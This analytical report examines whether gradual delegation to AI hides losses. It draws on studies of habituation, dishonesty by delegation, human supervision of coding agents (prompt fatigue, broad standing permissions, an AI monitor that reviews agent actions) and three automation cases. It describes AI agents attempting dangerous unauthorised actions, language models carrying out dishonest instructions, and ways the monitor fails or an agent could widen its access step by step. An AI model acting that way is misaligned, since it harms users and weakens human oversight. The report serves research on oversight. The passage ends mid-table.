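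The argument that AI's speed hides losses depends on how quickly people adapt. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* estimates this, though it is an observational study. The researchers counted how many of 2.18 billion Twitter posts, sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, mentioned the weather in each county and week. Because some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since 1981–1990, the researchers could test whether people with different recent weather reacted differently to the same temperature.

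In counties that had warmed over the previous five years, people commented less on warm weather and more on cold weather. In cold seasons, a week about 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average normally prompted extra posts, but this effect disappeared once a county had experienced such weeks for more than five years in a row. People seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even sooner, although that estimate is less precise and depends partly on the researchers' decision to look only at humid places.

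The researchers then checked whether extreme temperatures still bothered people. They scored how positive or negative posts were, using only posts that did not mention weather, so that complaints about the cold could not affect the result. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped talking about the weather. People in an office or a hospital could likewise stop mentioning a problem that still bothers them.

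People judge temperatures against those of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. By this standard, about a quarter of the years in projections for a century of high emissions would seem cooler than expected.

By this estimate, staff at the insurance office would compare the current share with its level two to eight years earlier. If each of those years counted equally, the reference would on average be five years old. It would still be 100% for the first two years of the decline, so staff with an alert threshold of 10 points would react in month 11, just as they would with a fixed reference. The decline would go unnoticed only if the share fell by no more than 2 points a year, and it would then take at least 30 years to reach 40%. This initially suggests that people would notice most rapid changes due to AI.

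However, a given week of January comes only once a year, so someone who has lived through five cold Januaries has had five years to adapt but only five exposures. The Twitter data cannot show whether the years or the exposures matter. If exposures matter, staff who see a new figure each month would compare it with the figures from two to eight months earlier. Those figures would be five months old on average, so the gap between them and the new figure would settle at 5 points, and the staff would never react.

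| What drives adaptation | Average age of the reference | Reaction to a fall of 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time that has passed | 5 years | Month 11 |
| Number of exposures | 5 months | Never |

The speed argument therefore depends on people adapting through exposure. Researchers could test this by showing groups the same slowly declining performance, some in daily reports and others in weekly ones, and recording when each group first objected. Time would matter more if the groups objected after about the same number of days, and exposure would matter more if they objected after about the same number of reports.

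The comparison between weather and institutional decisions is also limited because people feel the cold directly, whereas staff have to be told what share of decisions a colleague has read. Posts about the weather are mostly small talk, too. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study does not show whether people who stop remarking on temperatures also change their views on climate change, which depend on their politics and on what they think scientists agree about. Similarly, an employee who never mentions the AI system in casual conversation might still vote against expanding it.

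### Dishonesty by delegation

Delegation can change people's conduct immediately rather than gradually. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which cheating paid and had them instruct a machine to do the work. People asked for much more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or choose the examples it learned from than when they had to spell out what it should do. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to.

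Language models were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions that people had written. Specific prohibitions usually made the models comply less often.

The findings support the argument that delegation to AI can remove both the discomfort of giving a harmful instruction and the chance that someone will refuse it. A manager who sets the goal "keep payouts low" need not face what it would mean to write "reject valid claims from customers who are unlikely to appeal". A human claims handler who received that explicit instruction might refuse it, which would warn others that something was wrong.

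These experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice a slow decline, because they did not compare gradual with abrupt change. Researchers could add that comparison by shifting a machine's instructions slightly towards profit each week for one group of supervisors and all at once for another. Real organisations also have auditors, lawyers and customers, any of whom might object even if the machine did not.

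### A more direct test

The table below applies the five-part test for creeping normality to the studies of gradual change and shifting standards. The penny-jar entries describe the original results, which the replication did not confirm.

| Condition | Penny jars | Dots, faces and requests | Climate graphs | Weather posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | Yes, estimates about $4 too high | No, bad cases became rarer | Yes, in invented and real records | Yes, temperature records |
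| Measured perceptions | Yes, in study 2 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through posts |
| References differ with exposure | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| More resistance to the same change at once | Yes, originally | No loss to resist | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rival explanations | Money | Lack of warning or motivation | Failure to see the trend | Learning to live with the weather |

Only the penny-jar experiment compared gradual with abrupt change, so its failed replication removes the main experimental support for a difference between them. The evidence that people's reference points shift with exposure is stronger, but it concerns judgements of temperature, colour or faces. An institution's staff could shift their reference points in the same way and still refuse a change once somebody told them its full size.

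Democratic erosion would be a good subject for a more direct test, because people have a stake in their institutions and already hold opinions about them. Respondents could read about a fictional government that takes control of judicial appointments, the public broadcaster and the electoral commission. One group would read about all three measures at once. A second group would read about one measure in each of three surveys, four months apart. A third group would follow the same schedule, but each survey would also list everything the government had done so far. At the end, all three groups would rate the government and say whether they would vote against it.

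If the second group objects less than the first, small steps have reduced resistance, and the third group helps to show why. If the third group objects as strongly as the first, which read about everything at once, the second group had probably lost track of the earlier measures, and a fixed record would help. If the third group is as tolerant as the second, its members know the total and accept it, so a better record would make little difference.

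The surveys would have to be months apart, because people need time to get used to a change such as a new electoral commission. This makes the experiment expensive. It would need roughly 390 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in objections from 50% to 40%, and more at the start because some would drop out. The first group should also answer three surveys, with unrelated questions in the first two, so that practice or boredom doesn't cause a difference between it and the other groups.

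The same three groups would work for testing delegation to AI. In a new version of the penny jar experiment, an AI model could supply the estimates, which would go from accurate to 40% too high. The error would appear suddenly for one group of approvers and gradually for the other two. One of the two gradual groups would also see the model's original accuracy beside every new estimate.

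## How people's supervision of AI agents changes with use

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise AI over time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed a permission prompt before most of these actions, and the user approved or refused it. Each prompt briefly interrupts the user, and Anthropic can count the approvals and refusals.

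### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment on permission prompts comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automated check would replace most prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

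Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

These results support both sides of the argument about delegation. The prompts lost most of their effect within a single session, which fits the argument about approval fatigue. Anthropic counted prompts rather than hours, but it estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so a developer could reach 50 prompts in a morning. The automated check was as strict at the end of a session as at the start, as supporters of AI monitoring would expect.

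Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure, because about five in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may have brought careless habits from their own work, and others may not have understood the command, which rest would not fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the second possibility. It points out that prompts usually show a command and not its effects, and that a short, ordinary-looking command can run a script whose contents the user never sees.

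The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they might have approved the command whenever it appeared. The post does not report how many testers had answered 50 prompts or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time.

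Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions with the check's for each command. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Both stopped another 137. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which could have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Programmers protecting their own work might refuse more dangerous commands, but they would have to do so more than six times as often as the testers to match the check. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this experiment. This matters because a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

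People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They read plain descriptions instead of computer commands and had no other work to do. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9%. Cutting the number of prompts therefore did not make people noticeably more vigilant, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

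### Approvals and standing permissions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. They may be clicking without reading, or nearly all the prompts may be harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who refuses every dangerous command and someone who refuses none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of whether people would catch a dangerous command.

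The tester experiment makes users' 97% approval rate more worrying. Testers who had answered at least 50 prompts refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while a routine command usually gives them little to have an opinion about. Still, the contrast shows that people who approve nearly every command haven't given up on directing the agent.

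Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post from March, put the approval rate at 93%. This figure and the later one both show that people refuse few prompts, but they do not establish that approval is rising. If the figures were comparable, refusals would have fallen from 7% to 3% in under five months, but neither post gives the sample, the period or a definition of approval. The mix of prompts may also have changed, since some users write rules that remove routine prompts, and others switch prompts off and drop out of the count.

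There is better evidence that users see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing permission, a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

Standing permissions stay in place until someone removes them, so their growth can look like a rapid change in attitudes even when attitudes haven't changed. If 4% of users without a standing permission add one each month, and nobody removes theirs, the share of users with one will keep rising. An influx of new users would slow the rise. To find out whether attitudes have changed, Anthropic would have to compare people who joined in different months after the same amount of use.

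Anthropic reports that 5% of people write rules that allow any command, while another 43% write rules that allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, over eight times as many people have given the agent almost unlimited permission through a rule that looks narrower as have given it openly.

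This resembles creeping normality, but the data can't confirm it, because some users may not have realised how much they were allowing, while others may have understood and chosen the most convenient rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. A user who chose "always allow" in January has no particular reason to think about it in June, because the prompts that would have reminded them no longer appear.

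### From approving to interrupting

People can supervise an agent by approving each action or by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

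Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve or reject each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

People's reasons for interrupting only partly support this explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. They show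 that people were paying attention to the agent's progress, but not that they were watching for dangerous actions.

The share of turns that users interrupt could also rise while supervision of each action declined. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting that requires manual approval.

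The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred auto-approval from their first week. Following the same people over time would show how much of the difference came from experience.

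In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 programmers as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second half. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth.

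Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code also leaves less to comment on, and they didn't measure the code's quality. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably more because of longer queues than closer reading. Their data are good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed but weak evidence about why.

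Programmers report both paying less attention to agents over time and choosing where to focus it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they step back after an agent has worked reliably. But 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer.

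One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described skipping review when facing a deadline, then testing the result and delivering it. The researchers therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Their respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the study may miss lapses in attention that they didn't notice.

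### Whether experience makes people better supervisors

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have developed better instincts about when to intervene. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Looks Fine to Me*, giving 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault but passed the checks participants could run. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

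People with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding these hidden faults, which counts against the idea that using agents makes people good at supervising them. Skill in the programming language did help, as beginners fixed 16.7% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. If heavy use of agents also erodes programming skill, as some users fear, it could make people worse at supervising them.

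The experiment also suggests that a visible failure restores attention only briefly. In other tasks, the agent's code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. When a hidden fault came immediately after one of these failures, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a reliable agent will fail visibly too rarely to keep its supervisor alert.

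### Habituation or a reasoned change of method

These findings have two possible explanations. One is habituation, in which people tire of approving requests and pay less attention to them. The other is that people change their method for good reason, having learned which requests are harmless, and put their effort into plans, interruptions and checking the finished work. Both can be true of the same person, who might sensibly stop reading requests to open files and also fail to notice when a request is unusual.

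Users who have become habituated to approval prompts have lost protection without realising it, while users who have switched to another method of supervision may have lost very little. If people refuse a dangerous command only 17% of the time even before they have seen many prompts, the prompts provide little protection, and another method doesn't have to be very good to replace them.

Interrupting an agent or reviewing its work afterward works best for mistakes that people can undo. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four that a later review would catch too late.

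The following table shows what data could separate the two explanations.

| Measurement | Habituation predicts | A reasoned change predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of planted dangerous commands | Fall with use | Stay level, unless another check replaces them | Fell from about 17% to 5% among testers |
| Attention to risky and routine requests | Falls for both | Falls mainly for routine requests | Programmers say they check risky requests more closely |
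| Harmful actions that people stop by any method | Fall with experience | Hold steady or rise | Interruptions rise, but their link to harm is unknown |
| Faults found in finished work | Fall with experience | Hold steady or rise | No benefit from experience with agents in a small experiment |
| Response to seeing one's original settings | Surprise, and a wish to restore some prompts | Few changes | Not tested |

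Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often as its work becomes more complex, which would be a sign of acquiescence. This trend would be more informative than the overall approval rate, because complex work should give people more to question.

A better experiment would take place in people's own projects. With their consent, researchers could occasionally replace a routine prompt with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, at random times over several months. A person would succeed by refusing the prompt, interrupting the agent or finding the problem soon afterwards. With about 105 people new to the agent and 105 experienced with it, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 17% and 5%. Half of each group could also receive a monthly list of their standing permissions and the date they granted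 each one. If many of them then withdrew permissions, they had probably lost track of how much they were allowing.

The evidence that people habituate to individual prompts is fairly strong, because the experiment and people's own accounts agree. Many people also adopt other methods of supervision. It is not yet known whether those methods catch the dangerous actions that people no longer notice in prompts.

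### Handing approval to a second model

Anthropic's solution is to delegate approval as well. *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a second model that reviews actions "instead of you". In March 2026, users had to opt in to this check, which Anthropic calls auto mode. In August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

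These steps resemble a gradual transfer of control, but Anthropic announced each one, and users can switch back. The check adds supervision for people who had already turned prompts off, but Anthropic acknowledged in March that it was "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Auto mode also reverses some of the earlier drift towards broader permissions. While it is on, Claude Code ignores standing permissions that would allow almost any command, so those commands go to the check. This restores some protection for users who had forgotten writing such rules. The software counteracts an accumulated loss, but the old rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

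Anthropic tested the March version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. An AI check can therefore also treat an earlier approval as permission to go further, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.

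In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. The total harm also depends on how much work people delegate. Testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the check allowed 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the check let through more than the testers did. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, a far smaller increase.

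Data from real use also support the check, but less strongly. Of the manual-approval sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also not typical of all sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

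All these figures on auto mode come from the company that sells both the agent and the check, and it published most of them to justify a new default. The independent studies support its claim that human attention is unreliable, but none tests whether its check works. Users may not be able to find out either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users' only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer they have little or no control over.

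A steady block rate over one session also doesn't show that the check will stay as strict through years of updates. Outside auditors could test this by running every new version of the check on the same secret set of dangerous and harmless commands. They would also need to test sequences of actions, because an agent could gradually widen its own access through steps that each look acceptable.

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. This recreates Bainbridge's irony of automation, because the user has to take over when something unusual is happening, possibly after weeks without seeing an approval prompt.

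## Three cases of automation and what revealed the loss

Coding agents are too new to show how people discover a loss years after they delegated the work. Polish colonoscopy clinics, the Australian welfare system and airline cockpits offer three other cases of automation, although only the clinics used AI in the modern sense. The useful questions about each case are what people delegated, what they lost, who could have noticed, what revealed the loss and how long that took.

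### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen with a green box. The doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove, and so delegates only part of the search. But the doctor may become worse at finding adenomas without the software.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured this at four centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In examinations without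 AI during the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Detecting the loss required figures from before AI was introduced. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, about 3 points more than on days without it. A manager who compared only those days would have concluded that the software improved detection. The older figures suggest that the doctors had become worse without AI and were no better with it than they used to be. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in the same way, because the doctors in them also switched between working with and without it.

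The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists trends over time, a changing mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible causes. Doctors may also have searched less thoroughly because they were busier. After Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long each search lasted. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, which could happen if their first three months were unusually good and their rates then returned to normal.

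Differences in patients' age and sex do not seem to explain the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for them. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the share before AI.

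The two studies can both be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Their measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from doctors who had trained with AI, though it studied only six.

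It is unclear whether the Polish doctors had noticed their own decline, because Budzyń and colleagues did not report asking them. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study and works at one of the centres, was surprised by the result, which is weak evidence that his colleagues hadn't noticed either. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the team had not expected a drop and so collected no data on its causes.

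An individual doctor would have found the drop very hard to notice. The 19 doctors performed about 34 unassisted examinations each after AI arrived. A typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and in seven or eight at the new one. Luck alone often changes such a count by two or three. A doctor who misses an adenoma also gets no immediate sign of the mistake. Only someone who pooled the figures from all the doctors could have seen the drop.

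The last examinations took place in March 2022, and the researchers had finished collecting the data by the end of October. The paper appeared in August 2025, almost three and a half years after the last examinations. Some specialists knew the result sooner, since *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review from earlier in 2025, cites a version of it with a rate of 22.1%. Budzyń and colleagues note that the European society for this field had already urged caution about deskilling in its 2019 guideline, two years before these centres installed the software.

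This case does not establish creeping normality. The researchers compared two three-month averages, so they cannot tell whether the doctors got worse gradually or all at once, and nobody measured what the doctors considered a normal detection rate.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The system used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) sets out a public inquiry's findings on how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

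The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, describes the rule. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported their income. It demanded repayment from anyone who didn't.

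Someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, has an annual income of $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. Even if they correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, the system would infer that they had hidden $500 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, points out that the method works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

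The department delegated the checking as well as the arithmetic. According to extracts that Self-Employed Australia published from the inquiry's report, compliance officers used to contact recipients, examine their files and use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to produce evidence against the figure or face the debt and possibly a 10% penalty.

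Without these checks, the department could work much faster. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Shortly before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. That was roughly fifty times the earlier pace, although a notice is not quite the same as a reviewed file.

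Lawyers raised the main problem before the scheme began, warning in 2014 that using averages to calculate entitlements might not be consistent with social security law. Yet the proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal.

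After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, investigated the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law, so the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The commission made both findings on the balance of probabilities and judged the admissible evidence insufficient to prove a crime. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people.

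Many recipients appealed to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many first-tier decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. A win could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule for everyone else. The inquiry later recommended that the government publish important first-tier decisions and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

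The scheme ended quickly once someone with enough authority objected. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that aspects of the averaging process broke the law. In November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that a class action was settled in 2020 and that the government decided that year to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Estimates of the number of people affected differ. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives more than 400,000 people and $1.73 billion in unlawful debts. Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. His party had by then replaced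 the government responsible for the scheme.

Creeping normality explains little of this. The number of notices rose abruptly, and people became aware of the change as soon as they received one. They objected but lacked the power to stop the scheme. The scheme's most important feature was concealed from ministers, who approved a proposal that left it out. Recipients would have learned nothing new from a better record of how debt collection had changed.

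Creeping normality may have occurred inside the department, but the case for it is weak. Officers had used averaging in some form before Robodebt. Services Australia, the department's successor, describes a pilot in early 2015 followed by several versions under different names. Staff might have accepted the full scheme because each version resembled the last, but showing this would require evidence of what they considered normal at each stage. The 2014 legal advice also counts against this explanation, because lawyers objected to the change before it started.

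Robodebt also complicates the argument that AI's complexity makes decisions harder to review. Anyone with a pay slip and a calculator could have checked this rule, yet it stayed in use for more than four years.

### Airline flying

Airline pilots have delegated much of their work to machines for decades. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight director shows pilots who fly by hand which control movements to make. A flight management computer follows the planned route, and another system warns of faults. Pilots are supposed to supervise these systems closely, but they may lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation.

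Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, the group's hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When the pilots flew arrivals with both systems off, they strayed off course in one of 48 tasks.

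The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. They had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight management computer, a skill none of them practised. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

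The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced faults. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against another instrument, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times.

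Attention may be part of the explanation. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, but some pilots may simply be less attentive and would make more errors with or without years of automation. Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because the pilot is further removed from the task.

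The experiment is now more than a decade old, and it tested each pilot only once. It had no record of how well the pilots had navigated earlier in their careers and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows that they were weak at certain tasks, but not how much skill they had lost or when. The Federal Aviation Administration was also poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to a 2016 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

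Sometimes an accident reveals the weakness. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. As Rogelberg recounts, investigators found that the crew had not been effectively trained to fly by hand under these conditions. Five years later, most of Casner's pilots struggled with a similar fault in a test that gave them false airspeed readings.

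Many airlines routinely collect the data that their aircraft record on every flight and use software to search it for breaches of set limits, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. Analysts can then see whether a particular kind of breach is becoming more common. International standards require these programmes for large airliners, although they are voluntary in the United States.

This monitoring works well for tracking what an aircraft does, but it can't show what the pilots are thinking. In the altimeter test, it could have detected the 12 departures from the assigned altitude, but it would not have detected that five pilots never looked at another altimeter or that their minds often wandered. It also reveals very little about skills that pilots rarely use. Few flights include a serious instrument fault, so an airline may have years of clean data from pilots who could not handle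 one.

Averages can hide a decline even in skills that pilots do use. Suppose an airline's planes break a speed limit on 2% of automated approaches and 10% of hand-flown ones, and pilots fly one approach in 50 by hand. The overall rate is 2.16%. Years later, pilots fly only one approach in 200 by hand and break the limit on 20% of those. The overall rate has dropped to 2.09%, although pilots are now twice as likely to make the error when flying by hand. The airline would notice the decline only if it counted hand-flown approaches separately, and it would have far fewer of them to count than before.

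### Who had to read the records

The table compares the three cases.

| Question | Colonoscopy | Robodebt | Airline flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people delegate? | Part of the search for adenomas | Checking earnings and raising debts | Steering, navigation and fault detection |
| What did they lose? | Possibly, skill at searching without AI | Officers' checks and a lawful assessment | Probably, skill at navigating and diagnosing faults |
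| Who could have noticed? | Anyone who pooled the doctors' figures | Lawyers beforehand, recipients immediately | Instructors and airlines that tested pilots without automation |
| What brought it to light? | A comparison with rates from before AI | Complaints and appeals, then the Solicitor-General and the courts | Simulator tests and accidents |
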